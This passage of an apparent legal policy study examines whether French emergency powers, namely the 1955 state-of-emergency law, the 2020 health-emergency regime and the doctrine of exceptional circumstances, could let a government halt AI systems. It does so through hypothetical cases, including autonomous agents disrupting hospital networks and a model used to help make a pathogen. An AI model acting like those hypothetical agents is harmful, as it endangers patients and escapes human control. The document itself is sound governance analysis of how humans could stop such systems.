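Even a public chatbot would rarely meet the second condition, that the service incite or glorify terrorism, because most of the dangers that might justify halting an AI involve neither. A model that explains how to make a weapon may help a terrorist without encouraging terrorism. An agent that shuts down a hospital may be carrying out a terrorist attack, depending on the intention behind it, but it isn't urging others to do the same.

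A chatbot built by a terrorist group to recruit followers would clearly qualify. The harder case is a general-purpose model that sometimes praises an attack after users manipulate it. The law sets no minimum amount of unlawful content, so the minister could argue that a few answers are enough. But those answers might be a tiny fraction of the service's output, and a court would ask why the operator couldn't block them without cutting off every user.

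Paragraph II does not prevent the government from using other powers. The Prime Minister relied on exceptional circumstances to block TikTok in New Caledonia, and the Conseil d'État confirmed in 2025 that paragraph II did not rule this out. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that challenged the block, recalls in *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* that lawyers and journalists first assumed the government had relied on the 1955 law.

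### Penalties, expiry and appeals

Under article 13, breaching a movement ban, a closure or a weapons order carries up to six months in prison and a fine of 7,500 euros. Breaking house arrest carries up to three years and 45,000 euros. French criminal law multiplies the maximum fine by five for companies, which raises the 7,500 euros to 37,500, but that would still not deter a large AI developer.

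Article 13 sets no penalty for ignoring an order to interrupt an online service. Breaching the old press controls carried a penalty, but Parliament did not create an equivalent when it replaced those controls. An internet provider that refused to block a terrorist chatbot would therefore commit no offence under the 1955 law.

If an operator refuses to comply with a valid order, the authorities can also carry it out themselves. Bas explained that French authorities can normally do this only in an urgent case or when a statute allows it, and that the existence of criminal penalties otherwise rules it out. Article 13 removes that obstacle. It doesn't add to the measures that officials can order, however, so they couldn't use it to switch off a data centre that they had no power to close.

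Under article 14, every measure except the dissolution of a group ends with the emergency, which may end after only twelve days. A developer that had paused a training run could then resume it. House arrest orders also need renewing whenever an extension period ends.

Article 14-1 allows anyone affected to challenge a measure before the administrative courts. In the fastest procedure, a judge has 48 hours to rule on a serious and clearly unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom. The law presumes urgency only for people under house arrest, so an AI operator would have to show that its case is urgent.

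The table shows how the measures apply to the three cases. For Case C, it assumes a valid declaration, though a forecast alone would probably not justify one.

| Article | Case A: agents in a French data centre | Case B: service hosted abroad | Case C: training run in France | Missing element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: movement and residence bans | Can keep staff and vehicles away | Can restrict only people in France | Can keep staff and vehicles away | Power over the machines |
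| 6: house arrest | Can confine a person who is a threat and lives in the zone | Rarely reaches the people in charge | Hard to justify from a forecast | Power to order a shutdown |
| 6-1: dissolution | Can dissolve a group that helps the attacks | Can dissolve a French group that helps cause serious disorder | No serious breach of public order to rely on | Power over companies and machines |
| 8: closure | Meeting and event spaces only | None over the foreign site | Meeting and event spaces only | Data centres on the list of premises |
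| 9: weapons | None over ordinary servers or models | None | None over ordinary servers or models | Computers in the weapons categories |
| 10: requisition | Possible under the Defence Code | Possible for companies in France | Possible under the Defence Code | A measure within the 1955 law itself |
| 11, I: searches | Can copy data and sometimes remove equipment | Can search French offices and data accessible from them | Can gather evidence if someone at the site is a threat | Power to keep the system off |
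| 11, II: online services | Only a public service that incites or glorifies terrorism | The same, probably by blocking access in France | None, because the run has no public service | Power to act on other dangers |

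## How the 2015-2017 state of emergency was used and extended

France spent almost two years under a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. This was the longest use of the 1955 law so far, and Parliament rewrote much of the law during that time. The period is therefore the best available guide to an AI halt that lasts for months.

### Six extensions

The first extension took three days to enact. The Council of Ministers adopted the bill on 18 November 2015, the Assemblée nationale passed it on the 19th, and the Sénat passed it on the 20th, the day it became law. Halpérin and colleagues report that the Sénat was unanimous and that only six deputies voted against it.

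Parliament extended the emergency five more times. Most of the dates and figures below come from *Projet de loi prorogeant l'application de la loi n° 55-385* (2017) by Michel Mercier, the senator who monitored the emergency for the Sénat's law committee.

| In force | Legal basis | Stated reason | Searches | House arrests in force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2015 to 25 February 2016 | Decree, then a three-month extension | Paris attacks | 3,594 | 268 |
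| 26 February to 25 May 2016 | Three-month extension | Continuing terrorist threat | 167 | 68 |
| 26 May to 21 July 2016 | Two-month extension | Euro 2016 football tournament and Tour de France | Not authorised | 75 |
| 22 July to 21 December 2016 | Six-month extension, cut short | Nice attack | 602 | 91 |
| 22 December 2016 to 15 July 2017 | Extension to a fixed date | Presidential and parliamentary elections | 161 by 23 June | 63 on 28 June |
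| 16 July to 1 November 2017 | Extension to a fixed date | Time to pass a new security law | After Mercier's report | After Mercier's report |

The government meant the May 2016 extension to be the last, and it left out the power to search premises. *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle parlementaire de l'état d'urgence* (Raimbourg and Poisson, 2016), by the deputies who monitored the emergency for the Assemblée's law committee, gives two reasons for omitting searches. The police had already searched most of the places they had identified, and the Conseil constitutionnel had stopped them from copying data. A law of 3 June had also strengthened ordinary anti-terrorism powers. On 14 July President François Hollande said he did not want to renew the emergency unless something serious happened.

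That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The government proposed extending the state of emergency by another three months, and within a week Parliament had voted for six. Parliament also used the bill to pass eleven measures outside the 1955 law, including longer pre-trial detention for minors over 16 in terrorism cases. Raimbourg and Poisson objected to putting permanent criminal law into a bill extending the emergency.

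The fifth extension came early because Manuel Valls's government resigned on 6 December 2016, which would otherwise have ended the emergency on 22 December. Macron, the new President, asked for the sixth. In response, Senator Jacques Bigot reminded the law committee that Macron had written in a book, a month before the Valls government resigned, that France could not live permanently under exceptional rules and already had the legislation it needed.

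The condition of "imminent danger" did little to prevent extensions. In June 2017, after 19 months of the state of emergency, the Conseil d'État advised that the danger was still imminent, citing the situation in Iraq and Syria and the presence in France of people who shared the aims of Islamic State. It had warned in May 2016 that a state of emergency loses its purpose once permanent measures can deal with the threat, but it still supported each extension.

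Politicians also had more to fear from ending the emergency than from keeping it. Halpérin and colleagues noted that presidential candidates avoided challenging it because they would be blamed if an attack followed. The journal Revue Politique et Parlementaire observed in 2016 that support seemed to remain nearly unanimous at each renewal even as doubts about the emergency's effectiveness grew. Mercier told his committee that nobody would understand ending the emergency at that point, an argument that another senator, Pierre-Yves Collombat, called demagogic.

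### How the authorities used their powers

The authorities used their search power most heavily at the start. The police carried out 890 searches in the first week, most of them at night, and 2,700 in the first month. By 20 December 2015 they were carrying out fewer than 30 a day. During the 2005 riots, by comparison, the authorities had ordered one search and no house arrests.

Many of the early searches had little to do with known terrorist suspects. Raimbourg and Poisson found that slightly under half of the searches up to May 2016 were based at least partly on information from the intelligence services. Local police started almost all the others, which targeted lower-priority people, and in some cases they were openly looking for illegal weapons or drugs. In July 2016 the interior minister told prefects to focus on terrorism and violent radicalisation. Prefects then cited the terrorist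 threat in nearly every order, but that same month police searched the home of a man suspected of fraud in gold sales, who had apparently posed with a rifle on Facebook.

The number of people under house arrest fell from 268 to 68 in the spring of 2016 and then stayed between 60 and 100. Of the 63 people still under house arrest in June 2017, 11 had been confined for more than a year.

The authorities used other measures less often. Between 22 December 2016 and 28 June 2017, prefects created 18 protection zones, closed four places of worship and renewed nine earlier closures. They also issued 2,082 orders for identity checks and vehicle searches. Eight departments accounted for 90 per cent of these orders, while 32 mainland departments took no emergency measures of any kind. How strictly the authorities applied the law therefore depended a good deal on the local prefect.

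Website blocking and the seizure of computer equipment are more relevant to an AI operator. Raimbourg and Poisson describe blocking as hardly used, but the police regularly removed equipment. In the 161 searches of the fifth period, they copied data 14 times and removed equipment 27 times, although removal is meant to be the fallback. Judges seldom objected to the use of seized data. The Sénat's *Bilan de l'État d'urgence* counts 91 requests to the urgent applications judges from July 2016, of which they granted 81 and refused six. Most of the searches were of homes, so the equipment was probably phones and laptops, and the figures are weak evidence of what would happen in a data centre.

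### Did the emergency prevent attacks?

By June 2017 the Paris prosecutors' anti-terrorism section had opened 30 cases of terrorist conspiracy or planned individual attacks following emergency searches. Mercier gives the total number of searches as nearly 4,400, though his figures for each period add up to 4,524. On either count, about one search in 150 led to such a case.

The share of searches that led to terrorism cases rose as the searches became more selective. In early 2016, Revue Politique et Parlementaire reported five terrorism cases and 23 for glorifying or inciting terrorism from 3,289 searches. For the period from July 2016, the Sénat counted 25 cases for terrorism-related offences from 590 searches. The Sénat's category may be broader than the one the Paris prosecutors used, but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest better targeting.

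These counts are weak evidence of how many attacks the emergency prevented. Prosecutors might have opened some of the 30 cases without the search, but a search that leads to no prosecution may still clear a suspect, yield intelligence or scare someone into abandoning a plan. The government argued that the limited intrusion of 137 searches in five months should be weighed against the lives potentially saved, but this assumes that the searches saved lives, which is disputed.

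Senator Esther Benbassa, a critic of the state of emergency, told the law committee that it had not stopped the attacks in Magnanville, Nice or Saint-Étienne-du-Rouvray, and that Britain, Germany and Belgium had not suffered more attacks without one. But those countries faced different threats and had different police powers, and the attacks that succeeded in France don't show how many plots the emergency disrupted.

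Nobody compiled full national figures for traffic bans, closures, weapons orders or requisitions until July 2016. Police copied data in 14 cases during the fifth period, and the interior ministry could not tell Mercier what had happened next in eight of them.

Philippe Bas, the senator who chaired the law committee, said in the debate printed with Mercier's report that the measures had become almost useless after a few months, because people who expected a search took precautions. He argued that the threat could justify an emergency without making it useful. Raimbourg and Poisson called the results modest, although they considered the immediate response in November 2015 necessary.

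People subjected to wrongful searches received little compensation. By June 2017, judges had ruled on 78 challenges to searches ordered up to the end of 2016 and annulled 31 of the searches. Prefectures had accepted 51 of 241 compensation claims and paid 46,241 euros in total, or about 900 euros per accepted claim.

### The climate protesters

The United Nations climate conference, COP21, opened near Paris two weeks after the attacks. The interior minister placed 27 people under house arrest for the conference, between 24 November and 12 December 2015. He suspected the activists among them of planning violent protests but did not accuse them of terrorism.

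He defended the orders by arguing that the police were already guarding against further attacks and protecting the conference, and could not also contain violent demonstrations. Seven cases reached the Conseil d'État, which ruled on 11 December, the day before the orders expired. It held that the 1955 law does not require a direct link between the danger that led to the emergency and the threat posed by the person under house arrest. It let the orders stand, taking account of the demands on the police.

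Boucobza and Girard (2016), in *« Constitutionnaliser » l'état d'urgence ou comment soigner l'obsession d'inconstitutionnalité ?*, point to the phrase "operational necessities" in the advice given in the case by Xavier Domino, the magistrate who proposes a solution to the court. The reasoning has some force, because a riot can draw officers away from guarding a station or a concert hall against terrorists. But every large demonstration takes up police time, so by the same reasoning the government could restrict almost any protest during a long emergency. The main safeguard is that the minister must still have serious reasons to consider the individual a threat, and can't rely on a shortage of officers alone.

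Prefects went further in 2016, issuing 438 orders that banned people from certain areas during the protests against a labour reform, though the police delivered only 169 of them. In February, while debating the constitutional amendment, the Assemblée had rejected proposals that would have ruled out such uses by requiring a direct link to the original danger.

### What the Conseil constitutionnel upheld and struck down

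The Conseil constitutionnel did not examine the November 2015 law before it came into force. Valls told senators that parts of the law were constitutionally fragile and that he was very doubtful about referring it to the Conseil, because an unfavourable ruling could undo 786 searches and 150 house arrests. The Conseil therefore reviewed the 1955 law one provision at a time, as people affected by it brought challenges in court.

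On 22 December 2015, in a case brought by one of the climate activists, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld house arrest under the state of emergency. The text under review, reproduced in the Conseil's *Assignations à résidence dans le cadre de l'état d'urgence* (2015), limited confinement to twelve hours a day. The Conseil held that this limit kept house arrest from amounting to detention, which the Constitution places under the control of the ordinary courts, and that any longer daily confinement would count as detention.

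On 19 February 2016 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld searches, the closure of meeting places and bans on meetings, but struck down the copying of computer data. Catherine, Denolle and Duval (2017) explain in *Chronique de jurisprudence constitutionnelle française 2016* that the Conseil treated copying as equivalent to seizure and found no adequate safeguards for privacy. It also held that an emergency must not be excessive in relation to the danger behind it. This gives an operator a constitutional argument against repeated extensions, though the Conseil did not end the emergency on that ground.

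The Conseil constitutionnel limited the effects of its rulings. In September 2016 it struck down the search rules that had applied during the first week of the emergency, because they contained no conditions or safeguards, but it did not let defendants use the ruling to contest the resulting prosecutions. On 2 December 2016 it upheld the new system for copying data and seizing equipment, except for the power to keep data about a threat indefinitely when the police had found no offence. It gave Parliament until March 2017 to correct this.

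Parliament had required the minister to get permission from the urgent applications judge of the Conseil d'État to extend a house arrest past the twelve-month cap. On 16 March 2017, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down this requirement because the Conseil d'État might later have to decide whether the same house arrest was lawful. The minister could still order an extension without the judge's permission, but only if the person posed a particularly serious threat and there was new or additional evidence. The minister also had to take into account the time already spent under house arrest and how strict it had been.

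In June 2017 a judge in Lille applied this requirement and suspended two extensions. The Conseil d'État confirmed the decisions because the minister had offered no new evidence since March. Mercier thought the test unrealistic because a person under close supervision may remain dangerous without doing anything that creates new evidence.

Another June ruling struck down the power to ban from an area anyone "seeking to obstruct" the authorities, because the law did not require a risk to public order. In the sixth extension law, Parliament replaced that power with the narrower one now in article 5.

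### The failed constitutional amendment

Three days after the Paris attacks, Hollande proposed writing the state of emergency into the Constitution. The government argued that this would prevent a later Parliament, shocked by some event, from loosening the conditions for declaring a state of emergency. It would also give the police measures a firmer legal basis and let Parliament add stronger ones, such as identity checks that didn't require a specific risk.

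Boucobza and Girard thought the second aim was the real one. In their view, the government wanted to protect its measures from the Conseil constitutionnel in advance and keep them away from the ordinary courts. Esplugas-Labatut takes the opposite position in *Pour la constitutionnalisation de l'état d'urgence*, arguing that a constitutional text would legitimise the regime but could also set limits that an ordinary majority can't remove.

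The Sénat's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle de protection de la Nation* compares the competing versions of the bill. The Assemblée wanted to limit each extension to four months and the Sénat's law committee to three, but neither limited the number of extensions. The chambers could probably have settled this difference, but the bill also provided for stripping people of French nationality after serious convictions. The Assemblée's wording could apply to anyone, while the Sénat's covered only people with a second nationality. A constitutional amendment cannot proceed until both chambers approve identical wording, and Hollande abandoned the bill on 30 March 2016. As a result, the 1955 law still sets no maximum length for an extension. Less than four months after Hollande abandoned the bill, Parliament voted for a six-month extension.

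### Moving the powers into ordinary law

The law of 30 October 2017 let the government end the state of emergency two days later but keep its main powers. Gauvain (2017), in *Renforçant la sécurité intérieure et la lutte contre le terrorisme*, called this a "controlled exit".

The law created milder versions of four emergency measures, all for preventing terrorism. Prefects could set up protection perimeters around events and close places of worship that encouraged terrorism. The interior minister could order a person to stay within a municipality and report to the police, in place of house arrest. Searches, renamed "visits", continued, but a judge now had to authorise each one first.

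The government argued that the terrorist threat would last for years and that a state of emergency should not last that long. The new powers were narrower than the old ones, and this law would not have allowed anyone to confine a climate activist on the grounds that the police were busy. Critics replied that a temporary restriction of freedom was becoming permanent. Bas called the approach dangerous. He preferred to let the emergency lapse, since the government could declare another by decree at any time, and he valued the close supervision by judges and Parliament that applied during an emergency. Collombat feared that the government would permanently do away with civil liberties on the pretext of ending the emergency.

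Parliament met part of this objection. According to Terra Nova (2018), a think tank, it continued to monitor the new powers and set the four articles to expire in 2020. But it later postponed the expiry date, and in July 2021 made the powers permanent. By 2016, ending the emergency already meant taking away a tool that officials were used to. Raimbourg and Poisson wrote that year that officials who at first knew nothing about the emergency regime had since "tamed" it and were using it alongside their normal powers.

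### How a long AI halt might develop

A government would face similar incentives if it stopped an AI system under emergency law. A minister who allowed the system to restart would be blamed for any later incident, while nobody could prove that a longer halt had been unnecessary. If the system were a popular service, public pressure could push the government to end the halt. The measures of 2015 to 2017 fell mainly on a few thousand people with little political support, whereas millions of users would notice the loss of a chatbot every day. A training run has no users to complain, so the halt in Case C, where the danger is only a disputed forecast, could be the easiest to prolong politically, although it has the weakest legal basis.

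The COP21 ruling could help with that legal basis if France were already under a state of emergency for another reason. The government would not have to show that the training run itself justified a declaration, only that the conditions of the particular measure were met, such as serious reasons to think that a manager's behaviour was a threat. The ruling would not add a power to switch off the machines. It could also allow a government that declared an emergency over AI to use house arrest against people planning violent protests on an unrelated subject.

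The government would find it harder to produce evidence for a halt as the months passed. The March 2017 ruling applies only to house arrest, and a court might demand less justification for restricting a company's freedom to do business than a person's freedom of movement. Still, an operator could argue by analogy that the state can't rely indefinitely on the evidence it had on the first day. A model that is switched off causes no new incidents, so the government would face the difficulty Mercier described. It would need to use the halt to test the model or examine the operator's records, and be ready to lift the order if the results were reassuring.

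If the government still feared a restart, it would probably ask Parliament, before the emergency ended, for a permanent power to stop AI systems. The new law could improve on the 1955 law by naming the machines, defining the danger and requiring a judge's approval. But deputies would write it during a crisis and against a deadline, and the history of the 2017 law suggests that an expiry date would be a weak safeguard.

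## Closing whole activities by decree: the health emergency of 2020

In March 2020 the French government closed most shops, restaurants and places of entertainment within a few days, without declaring a state of emergency under the 1955 law. Parliament then created a separate regime for health disasters. That regime has since lapsed, but one of its powers was closer to a power to stop an industry than anything in the 1955 law.

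### Why the government did not use the 1955 law

The epidemic could probably have met the 1955 law's calamity trigger, since Houillon's 2005 report had named epidemics among the possible calamities, but the law's powers were less suitable. Article 5's local movement bans were a doubtful basis for confining a whole population to its homes, and article 8's closure list did not include clothes shops. House arrest and police searches are of little use against a virus, and nothing in the law deals with quarantine or medicines.

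The government therefore began by using its existing powers. On 14 March the health minister, Olivier Véran, closed restaurants, bars, cinemas and non-essential shops under article L. 3131-1 of the Public Health Code. The version of the article reproduced by SPLF (2020), a society of lung specialists, allowed the minister to order any proportionate measure against a serious health threat.

Two days later the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, ordered the lockdown by decree. *Les libertés économiques en période de crise sanitaire*, a law review article, points out that the Code gave the power to make such decisions to the health minister. Philippe's decree therefore cited "exceptional circumstances" as well as the Code. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi d'urgence pour faire face à l'épidémie* (2020) accepted that the doctrine of exceptional circumstances could support the decree,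 but agreed with the government that health disasters needed a clear framework of their own. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale (2020) said one aim of the bill was to create a legal basis for the lockdown, which had already begun.

### What the law of 23 March created

The government could declare a health emergency when the nature and gravity of a health disaster endangered the population's health (Gelblat and Marguet, *État d'urgence sanitaire*, 2020). The Council of Ministers declared it by decree, for all or part of the country. The decree had to give reasons, unlike a decree under the 1955 law, and the government had to publish the scientific data behind it.

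The Conseil d'État distinguished two levels of crisis. The health minister could act alone in response to a health threat, but the Prime Minister gained the most restrictive powers only in a proven disaster. The Conseil also proposed that the first period last a month instead of twelve days, because of the nature of a health disaster.

The national human rights commission objected to both the definition and the one-month period. It warned that the definition was so imprecise that a government might use it in almost any circumstances (CNCDH 2020), though the Conseil d'État had found it precise enough. The vagueness would have helped a government trying to halt AI, because the text did not say what had to cause the disaster.

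As under the 1955 law, only a statute could extend the emergency, and the government had to keep both chambers informed of its measures. The Conseil d'État had advised against including the duty to inform them. A scientific committee also had to give its opinion before any extension, and it published its advice. The President of the Republic appointed its chair, the presidents of the two chambers appointed one member each, and the government chose the others. The first extension bill (Sénat, 2020) cites the committee's unanimous view that the emergency powers were still needed. A similar committee for AI could give a court an assessment that came from neither the minister nor the operator, though the government would pick most of its members.

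### From closing shops to limiting a business activity

Article L. 3131-15 let the Prime Minister use ten powers by decree, solely to protect public health.

| Power | Possible use against an AI system |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: restrict movement and confine people to their homes | Keeps staff away, but they can work remotely |
| 3 and 4: quarantine and isolate people | None |
| 5: close categories of premises open to the public, and meeting places | Does not cover an ordinary data centre |
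| 6: limit or ban gatherings and meetings | None |
| 7: requisition people, goods and services | Could obtain technicians or equipment for the health response |
| 8: control prices | None |
| 9: make medicines available to patients | None |
| 10: limit freedom of enterprise by any other regulatory measure | Could suspend a type of AI activity |

The fifth power closed far more businesses than article 8 of the 1955 law could have, because "premises open to the public" includes shops and restaurants. But it would not have covered a data centre that customers never enter.

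Parliament reworded the seventh power within seven weeks. The March text allowed the state to requisition goods and services, and the people needed to run them. The law of 11 May, which COVID Law Lab (2020) reproduces, allowed it to requisition "any person" and all goods and services necessary to fight the disaster. The state could therefore requisition people who had no connection to requisitioned goods or services.

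The tenth power is the most relevant to AI because it applied to business activity itself, while the others applied to a place, a person, a gathering or a product. A Prime Minister could have used it to forbid companies to run autonomous agents connected to hospital networks, wherever in the emergency area their computers were. The decree wouldn't have needed to treat a data centre as a meeting place.

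The clause allowed only "regulatory" measures, meaning general rules, so the decree would have had to describe an activity rather than name one company. A prefect authorised by the Prime Minister could then have applied the rule to an individual operator, but the health minister could not, because the minister's power to issue individual orders covered only the first nine powers. The measure's sole purpose also had to be to end the health disaster. The clause mentioned freedom of enterprise but not freedom of expression, so the operator of a public chatbot could have argued that it didn't authorise the government to cut off millions of users' access to information.

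The penalties were designed for individuals. A person who broke a lockdown rule usually paid a fixed fine of 135 euros, and prison became possible only after repeated breaches. But the authorities could also carry out a measure themselves, as under the 1955 law. Parliament had added this power on the Conseil d'État's advice. Officials with a valid order under the tenth power could therefore have gone to a data centre to carry it out.

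### What the Conseil d'État allowed

The Conseil d'État advised on the rules it later judged. Its vice-president, Lasserre (2021), wrote in *Le Conseil d'État face à la crise sanitaire du Covid-19* that it had examined all the texts on which the crisis policy rested, and that the government very often followed its recommendations. This dual role could make an operator doubt its impartiality, but its urgent applications judges did rule against the government.

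The judge twice ordered the government to loosen its restrictions on worship. When the first lockdown eased in May 2020, the government kept a ban on gatherings in places of worship, except for funerals. On 18 May the judge held that the ban was disproportionate, noting that the government allowed gatherings of up to ten people elsewhere. He gave the Prime Minister eight days to replace it with something less strict. On 7 November, during the second lockdown, the judge refused to suspend a new ban on services because the epidemic was worse and people could still visit places of worship individually. Three weeks later, the government allowed services but capped attendance at 30 people in every building. The judge ordered it to change the rule within three days because the same cap applied to a chapel and a cathedral.

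In the drone case, also decided on 18 May 2020, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme asked the judge to stop Paris police from using drones with cameras to check that people obeyed the health rules. The judge accepted the purpose of the surveillance, but found that the drones could fly low enough to identify people. Data protection law therefore required the state to adopt a legal text governing their use, even during a health emergency, and it had not done so. The judge ordered the state to stop using the drones for this purpose until it adopted such a text or fitted them with equipment that made identification impossible.

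The government won the cases that most resemble an order stopping an industry. On 11 December 2020 the judge refused to reopen ski lifts to the public. Resort operators had taken health precautions, but the government wanted to avoid large movements of holidaymakers while the virus was still circulating widely. Professionals and young members of ski clubs could still use the lifts.

On 23 December the judge also left cinemas and theatres closed. He found that the closure seriously affected several freedoms, including artistic freedom, and that the risk in a cinema with strict precautions was lower than at many other indoor events. He allowed the closure to continue because infections were high and rising and a new variant had appeared in Britain. A lasting general risk of infection would not have been enough to justify it.

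The ski ruling would help a government stop a data centre that was not itself causing harm, if the government could show that an operator was likely to move dangerous work there. An operator could use the worship rulings to challenge a uniform rule, such as one that stopped small research models along with agents capable of attacking networks. In the cinema case the judge tied the closure to current conditions, so a government would need to keep its evidence up to date during a halt.

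### Two periods of use, then repeal

Parliament declared the first health emergency itself, in the law that created the regime. The emergency took effect on 24 March 2020 and was set to last two months. The government asked for a two-month extension from 24 May, but Parliament extended it only to 10 July, the date given in the circular from the Ministère de la Justice (2020).

A decree of 14 October 2020 started the second emergency on 17 October. Parliament extended it to 16 February 2021, according to the Assemblée nationale bill for the next extension, and then to 1 June. Some overseas territories had later emergencies, which ran as late as March 2022 according to a report to the Assemblée nationale. Other statutes gave the government lighter powers between and after the two national emergencies.

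Parliament originally set the regime to expire in April 2021 and postponed that date twice, the second time to 31 July 2022 in the *Loi no 2021-1465 du 10 novembre 2021* (2021). In December 2020 the government proposed a permanent replacement. The bill's impact study, on the Assemblée nationale's site, described three health emergency regimes that fitted together poorly. After strong opposition, the government never brought the bill to a debate.

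By the summer of 2022 the regime was about to become unusable, although its articles would stay in the Code. The Conseil d'État called this hard to read, in an opinion quoted in an Assemblée nationale amendment (2022). Senators preferred to repeal the articles. Bas (2022), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi maintenant provisoirement un dispositif de veille*, explained that express repeal would prevent a later Parliament from reviving the whole regime with one short provision. He told the Sénat that a government wanting exceptional powers would have to negotiate them one by one, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Confinement, passe sanitaire et port du masque*.

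The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi mettant fin aux régimes d'exception* (2022), repealed the trigger, the scientific committee and all ten of the Prime Minister's powers from 1 August 2022. It kept the detailed rules on quarantine and isolation and moved them to articles L. 3131-12 and L. 3131-13, so the Code now has rules on isolating patients where the trigger used to be.

Article L. 3131-1 is still in force, but it no longer gives the health minister a general power to order proportionate measures. The current text, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L3131-1 of the French Public Health Code*, allows the minister two kinds of measure against a serious health threat: regulating the organisation and operation of the health system, and ordering quarantine or isolation. The minister could therefore no longer use the article to close France's restaurants, as happened in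 March 2020.

The Code also still requires every hospital to have a crisis plan. Article L. 3131-8 (translated by French Business Law) lets a prefect requisition any necessary goods and services when an influx of patients or the health situation justifies it, but only if the head of the regional health agency proposes it. *Article L3131-9* (also translated by French Business Law) gives the Prime Minister and the prefects of the larger defence zones the same power in more serious cases.

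The government now tends to rely on such health-system tools. During the heatwave of June 2026, Lecornu activated the highest level of ORSAN, a plan for managing hospitals and other care in a crisis (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Canicule*, 2026).

### Testing the regime on an outbreak and on Case A

If someone had used an AI model to help make a pathogen and an epidemic had followed, the 2020 trigger would have covered the epidemic once it became serious enough, whatever its origin. But stopping the model would not have stopped a pathogen that was already spreading. To use the tenth power, the government would have needed to show that the halt helped to end the disaster, for example because people were still using the model to produce the pathogen. The operator might have replied that it had blocked those requests, or that researchers were using the same model to develop a treatment.

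Under the current Code, the health minister could isolate patients and reorganise hospitals but could not order the operator to stop. It is doubtful that even the 2020 regime would have applied before the outbreak began, because the Conseil d'État read it as requiring a proven disaster. That requirement would also have excluded Case C, the training run that experts only predict will be dangerous.

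Case A, where agents in a French data centre are disrupting hospitals, would have suited the 2020 regime better. The Conseil d'État gave epidemics as just one example of a health disaster. A few hours of cancelled appointments would hardly have qualified, but a long failure of emergency departments across several regions might have. Suspending the agents would also have acted directly on the cause, so the government could have defended the decree as a measure to end the disaster.

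Today the health minister could probably order hospitals to disconnect from an infected network or stop using a particular AI tool, since both concern the operation of the health system. The minister could try to extend this power to the AI operator by arguing that its agents are preventing the health system from operating. That reading is weak because it would give the minister power over anyone whose activity affected hospitals, including electricity suppliers and haulage firms, even though Parliament replaced "any proportionate measure" with a much narrower list.

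A prefect could still requisition technicians, spare servers or ambulances to keep patients safe, but those orders would not stop the agents. An order to an operator to shut down its machines is harder to describe as a requisition of goods or services.

### Could Parliament pass an AI statute within days?

In 2020 Parliament created the health emergency less than a week after the government sent its bill to the Conseil d'État. Three documents record the main stages: the Sénat's *Projet de loi d'urgence pour faire face à l'épidémie de covid-19* (2020), the Assemblée nationale's amended version under the same title (2020), and the joint committee report by Guévenoux and Savary (2020).

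| March 2020 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 17 | The Conseil d'État receives the bill |
| 18 | The Conseil d'État gives its opinion and the Council of Ministers adopts the bill |
| 19 | The Sénat's law committee adopts its version |
| 20 | The Sénat passes the bill in the early morning, and the Assemblée's law committee examines it |
| 21 | The Assemblée's amended version |
| 22 | A joint committee agrees on a text and Parliament gives final approval |
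| 23 | The President signs the law |

A government could copy much of this law for AI. The decree in the Council of Ministers, the one-month limit and the later vote in Parliament would need few changes. Parliament could also declare the first AI emergency in the statute itself, as it did in 2020, and skip the initial decree.

The list of powers would be harder to write. It was clear what closing a restaurant meant, but deputies would have to decide whether an AI halt covered saved copies of a model, customers' private systems and university research. Those who drafted the 2020 law could work from the 1955 law and several days of lockdown measures, and Parliament still had to revise the powers in May. The drafters of an AI bill would have no such practice to draw on unless officials had prepared a text beforehand.

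Agreement between the chambers also mattered. In 2020 the joint committee settled their differences in one day. Without a deal, the bill would have needed further readings before the Assemblée could have the last word. The government had a majority in the Assemblée, and few members of Parliament wanted to delay the law while an epidemic was already filling hospitals. Case A might produce similar agreement, but in Case C the operator's experts would tell deputies there was no danger, and some deputies would worry about driving AI companies out of France.

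EU law also normally requires a government to notify the European Commission of draft rules aimed at online services and wait three months before adopting them. The government can ask to skip the wait when a serious and unforeseeable event threatens public health or safety. If it failed to notify the Commission when required, an operator could ask a French court not to apply the rules.

The speed of 2020 also weakened judicial review somewhat. Nobody referred the law of 23 March to the Conseil constitutionnel before it took effect. A companion bill, reviewed in the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi organique d'urgence* (2020), suspended the deadlines for sending constitutional questions raised in court cases to the Conseil constitutionnel. Champeil-Desplats, in *Le Conseil constitutionnel face à lui-même*, notes that it also suspended the Conseil constitutionnel's own three-month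 deadline for answering them. The Conseil constitutionnel approved the bill on 26 March because of the particular circumstances, although Parliament had not waited the fifteen days the Constitution requires before debating such a bill. If Parliament did the same in an AI crisis, an operator could still go to the urgent applications judge, but it might wait much longer for a ruling on the statute itself.

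Parliament could therefore probably pass an AI statute in about a week, if the harm was visible and the chambers agreed. In Case A the agents could do most of their damage in that time, and in Case C the run could finish. The lockdown of 2020 began six days before the President signed the law, so a government acting as quickly against AI would need another legal basis for its first order.

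## Cutting off an online service: exceptional circumstances and the TikTok case

A government that had to act against an AI service before Parliament could pass a law might rely on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, which requires neither a statute nor a declaration. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe cited it for the first lockdown in 2020, and Prime Minister Gabriel Attal used it in May 2024 to block TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The Conseil d'État's April 2025 judgment on the TikTok block is the French ruling on emergency powers that is closest to an AI halt. It annulled Attal's decision but also set out when the executive may cut off an online service without statutory authority.

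### The wartime cases

In October 1916 the war minister dismissed Heyriès, a civilian draughtsman with the army engineers in Nice. A 1905 statute entitled public employees to see their personnel file before any disciplinary measure. In September 1914, however, the government had suspended that right by decree for the duration of the war. Heyriès argued that a decree could not suspend a statute.

The Conseil d'État (1918) rejected his claim. It reasoned that the President had a constitutional duty to execute the laws and therefore to keep public services running, and that opening the files would often have prevented disciplinary action during the fighting. The decree also let employees ask for a review of their cases after the war. An early case note, republished as *Pleins pouvoirs du gouvernement pendant la guerre et droit à la communication* (2015), points out that the judges had no wartime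 legislation to rely on, so they had to derive the power to suspend a statute from a constitutional text.

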